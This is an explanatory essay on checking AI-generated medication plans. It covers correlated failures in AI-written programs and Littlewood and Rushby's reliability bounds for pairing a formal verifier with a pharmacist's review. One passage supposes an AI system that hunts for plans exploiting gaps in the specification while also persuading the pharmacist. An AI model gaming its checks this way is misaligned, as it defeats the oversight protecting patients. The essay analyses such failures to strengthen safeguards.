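Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

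Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. But one program failed on 10,469 inputs, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting that program. Voting did much less to correct the shared geometrical mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

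A larger study had less favourable results. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then measured how often the rest passed every remaining test for a problem.

The average program did so 88 per cent of the time, and a vote of five programs did so 91 per cent. That gain was 44 per cent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, that share was only 24 per cent. Asking a model for unconventional solutions made little difference. Even the most reliable pair of models, at 97 per cent, did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, at 98 per cent.

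Nogueira and colleagues also found that failures coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. That is a bad sign for a hospital, which would want a second specification mainly for its unusual patients. Several of the models they tested were old or small, so the error rates are a poor guide to the best current systems. But the programs that Ron and colleagues studied came from newer models and also failed together.

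Both experiments tested programs written to one given specification, not separately written specifications. *Reliability via N-version programming*, a reanalysis of the missile experiments, notes that people often suspect a shared specification of causing the same mistakes in different programs, but mentions no published study that isolates its effect. Separately written specifications would remove that cause, but the AI systems would still have to interpret the same statement of what people want and could misread it in the same way, as happened in the AUXSPEC experiment.

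The hospital would probably gain more from specifications that rely on different knowledge than from more versions of the same one. A second specification could leave out blood levels and reject any dose larger than those doctors have safely given to similar patients. It would be cruder than the patient model, but an error in the clearance figure wouldn't affect it.

### Combining a verifier with a pharmacist

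A pharmacist's check differs even more in kind. Littlewood and Rushby worked out how much combining such different checks can achieve, starting from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Either of the reactor's two protection systems can shut it down. One ran on about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. Its designers had to show that it would fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it was needed. The other was hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

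In the hospital, the pharmacist is the fallible check. She accepts a randomly chosen harmful plan with probability p_A. The specification, patient model and verifier together form the possibly perfect check, which is perfect if it never accepts a harmful plan. The probability that it isn't perfect is p_B.

A harmful plan reaches the patient only if both checks accept it. Splitting that probability according to whether the formal check is perfect gives:

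P(both accept) = P(both accept | perfect) × (1 − p_B) + P(both accept | imperfect) × p_B

The first product is zero, because a perfect check never accepts a harmful plan. For the second, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that an imperfect check accepts every harmful plan that the pharmacist accepts. This leaves:

P(both accept) ≤ P(pharmacist accepts | imperfect) × p_B = p_A × p_B

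The last step holds because whether the specification contains a mistake is settled before anyone picks a plan, and such a mistake doesn't make the pharmacist more likely to miss a problem in a randomly chosen plan. If p_A and p_B are both 1 per cent, on average at most 0.01 per cent of harmful plans get past both checks.

If two pharmacists each miss 1 per cent, multiplying their miss rates would be a mistake, because they may find the same plans difficult. The formula here already allows for the worst possible overlap, so the bound holds even if the verifier fails on exactly the plans that the pharmacist misses.

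Suppose an AI system proposes 100,000 harmful plans, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the specification is wrong and the verifier passes them all. If the specification is right, none reach patients. If it is wrong, all 100,000 reach patients with the verifier alone, but only about 1,000 do when the pharmacist also checks them. The pharmacist therefore reduces the average from 1,000 to 10.

The pharmacist has to read every plan to provide this protection. If she reads a random tenth of them, she effectively accepts 90.1 per cent of harmful plans, and the bound rises from 0.01 to 0.9 per cent. Reading a sample would still help the hospital discover the mistake sooner, but it would directly stop few harmful plans.

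### Perfect in what sense

Littlewood and Rushby define a perfect check as one that never has a critical failure. They reject a valid proof as a substitute, because the specification may be wrong. The hospital's 1 per cent must therefore include both the chance of a fault in the verifier and the chance that someone forgot a drug interaction or chose the wrong blood limit.

If the hospital knows that its specification is only a rough stand-in for safety, p_B is 1. The bound is then p_A, which doesn't reflect any benefit from the verifier, even if the verifier stops most harmful plans. This limits the argument to properties that people might realistically specify without exceptions. The argument could work for a maximum dose of one drug, but hardly for "harmful advice".

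The bound also requires that the plans don't depend on the specification's mistakes. An AI system breaks this condition if it searches for plans that both checks will accept. If the specification has a gap, the system may find plans that exploit it and also look convincing to a pharmacist. If she accepts 60 per cent of those plans, the overall figure is 0.6 per cent, which is 60 times the bound the hospital calculated from ordinary plans.

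### Uncertainty about the two numbers

So far we have assumed that the hospital knows both probabilities exactly. In practice it has to estimate them, and the errors in the two estimates may be correlated. If the hospital misunderstands a new drug, the specification is more likely to be wrong and the pharmacists more likely to miss an overdose.

In one hypothetical case, there is a 90 per cent chance that the hospital understands the drug well, which makes p_A and p_B both 0.5 per cent. Otherwise both are 5.5 per cent. Each still averages 1 per cent, but their product averages about 0.03 per cent, three times the earlier figure. In the most extreme case, there is a 1 per cent chance that both checks are certain to fail, and otherwise neither ever fails. The combination then fails 1 per cent of the time, as often as either check alone.

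Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term, C, for causes that could defeat both checks:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value of C for a well-designed safety system, the same limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. With p_A at 1 in 1,000 and p_B at 1 in 100, the total risk is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. Improving either check would then at most halve the risk.

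A hospital could easily have a larger C. If one in 1,000 harmful plans is harmful because the patient's chart shows the wrong weight, and the verifier and the pharmacist both use that chart, then C is 0.1 per cent. That is ten times the 0.01 per cent from the two checks themselves, so weighing the patient again would help more than improving the proof.

Bev Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo later found a way to avoid estimating how the two uncertainties are related. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident that p_B is below 1 in 10,000. The doubts of 5 and 10 per cent add up to 15 per cent, so the assessor can be at least 85 per cent confident that the combination's probability of failure is below 1 in 100 million.

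The chance that an assessor is wrong about two checks may matter more than how reliable the checks are claimed to be. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, consider an assessor who is 95 per cent confident that one check fails less than once in 100,000 cases, and 95 per cent confident that the other has less than a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect. The average probability that both checks fail could still be as high as 5 per cent, because the assessor hasn't ruled out a 5 per cent chance that both are useless.

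If the assessor can also be certain that the first figure is no worse than 1 in 1,000 and the second no worse than 1 in 10, the limit on the average falls to about 5 in a million. The hospital may therefore gain more from ruling out a very bad pharmacist and a very bad specification than from refining its estimate of good ones.

### Learning whether the formal check is perfect

Testing can't easily show that a check is perfect, because one that fails once in a billion cases will pass almost any test too. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability below some tiny threshold ε. If p_B is now the probability that the check isn't quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

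P(both fail) ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

The threshold depends on how often people will need the check. In their example, a reactor needs shutting down about 100 times in its life, so an ε of 1 in 10,000 leaves about a 1 per cent chance of any failure. A hospital that expects 100,000 harmful plans would need an ε of 1 in 10 million for the same assurance.

Zhao and colleagues then calculated how much a record of tests without failures would help. In their example, ε is one in a million. The table gives upper limits, at 90 per cent confidence, on the probability that a program isn't quasi-perfect. Its two right-hand columns assume different shares of perfect programs among those the developers might have written.

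| Tests without a failure | At least 22% perfect | At least 90% perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 74% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

The 22 per cent is loosely based on Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which six of the 27 programs never failed. With that starting point, even 100,000 successful tests barely change the result, because a program that fails slightly more often than once in a million will probably pass them all.

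The hospital can't get ten million harmful test plans from its own records. An AI system could invent them, but someone would have to identify the harmful ones without relying on the specification being tested. So in practice the estimate of p_B will depend mostly on how thoroughly people have audited the specification. Zhao and colleagues add that an assessor who sees the fallible check fail may think the whole problem is difficult and so doubt the other check too. For example, an assessor who has watched a pharmacist miss several kidney problems has reason to recheck the patient model.

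### When the pharmacist sees the certificate first

A pharmacist who knows that the verifier has approved a plan may review it less carefully. That would usually be reasonable, since the specification is probably correct. But when the verifier approves a harmful plan, the formal check has failed, and the hospital needs her review to catch the harm.

Her usual error rate is then the wrong number to put in the formula. Suppose she misses 1 per cent of harmful plans when they come without a certificate and 20 per cent when they come with one. The combination then fails up to 0.2 per cent of the time, 20 times as often as the hospital calculated. GPT-4's wrong answers swayed raters in a study by Recchia and colleagues. A certificate might be even more persuasive, because it rarely accompanies a mistake.

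The hospital can avoid some of this by having her record her verdict before she sees the verifier's result. It can also measure the effect by occasionally giving her a harmful plan with a certificate, and stopping the plan before it reaches a patient. The certificates must look genuine, and the plans should contain mistakes that a specification could plausibly miss.

Hiding the certificate doesn't help if she wrote the specification. Suppose she chose the clearance of 6 litres an hour because she was thinking of healthy adults. She may then approve 2,400 milligrams for the patient with weak kidneys for the same reason. If half of the possible specification mistakes come from beliefs that she would also apply to individual plans, she will miss all of the resulting overdoses and perhaps 1 per cent of the rest. The combination then fails up to about 0.5 per cent of the time, still half as often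 as the verifier alone.

She would still notice some mistakes that an outsider wouldn't, such as a number a programmer copied wrongly from her notes. That makes her useful when the hospital audits the specification. To review the plans, the hospital should choose someone who had no part in writing the specification, and give that person the patient's original blood results instead of the figures the model produced from them.
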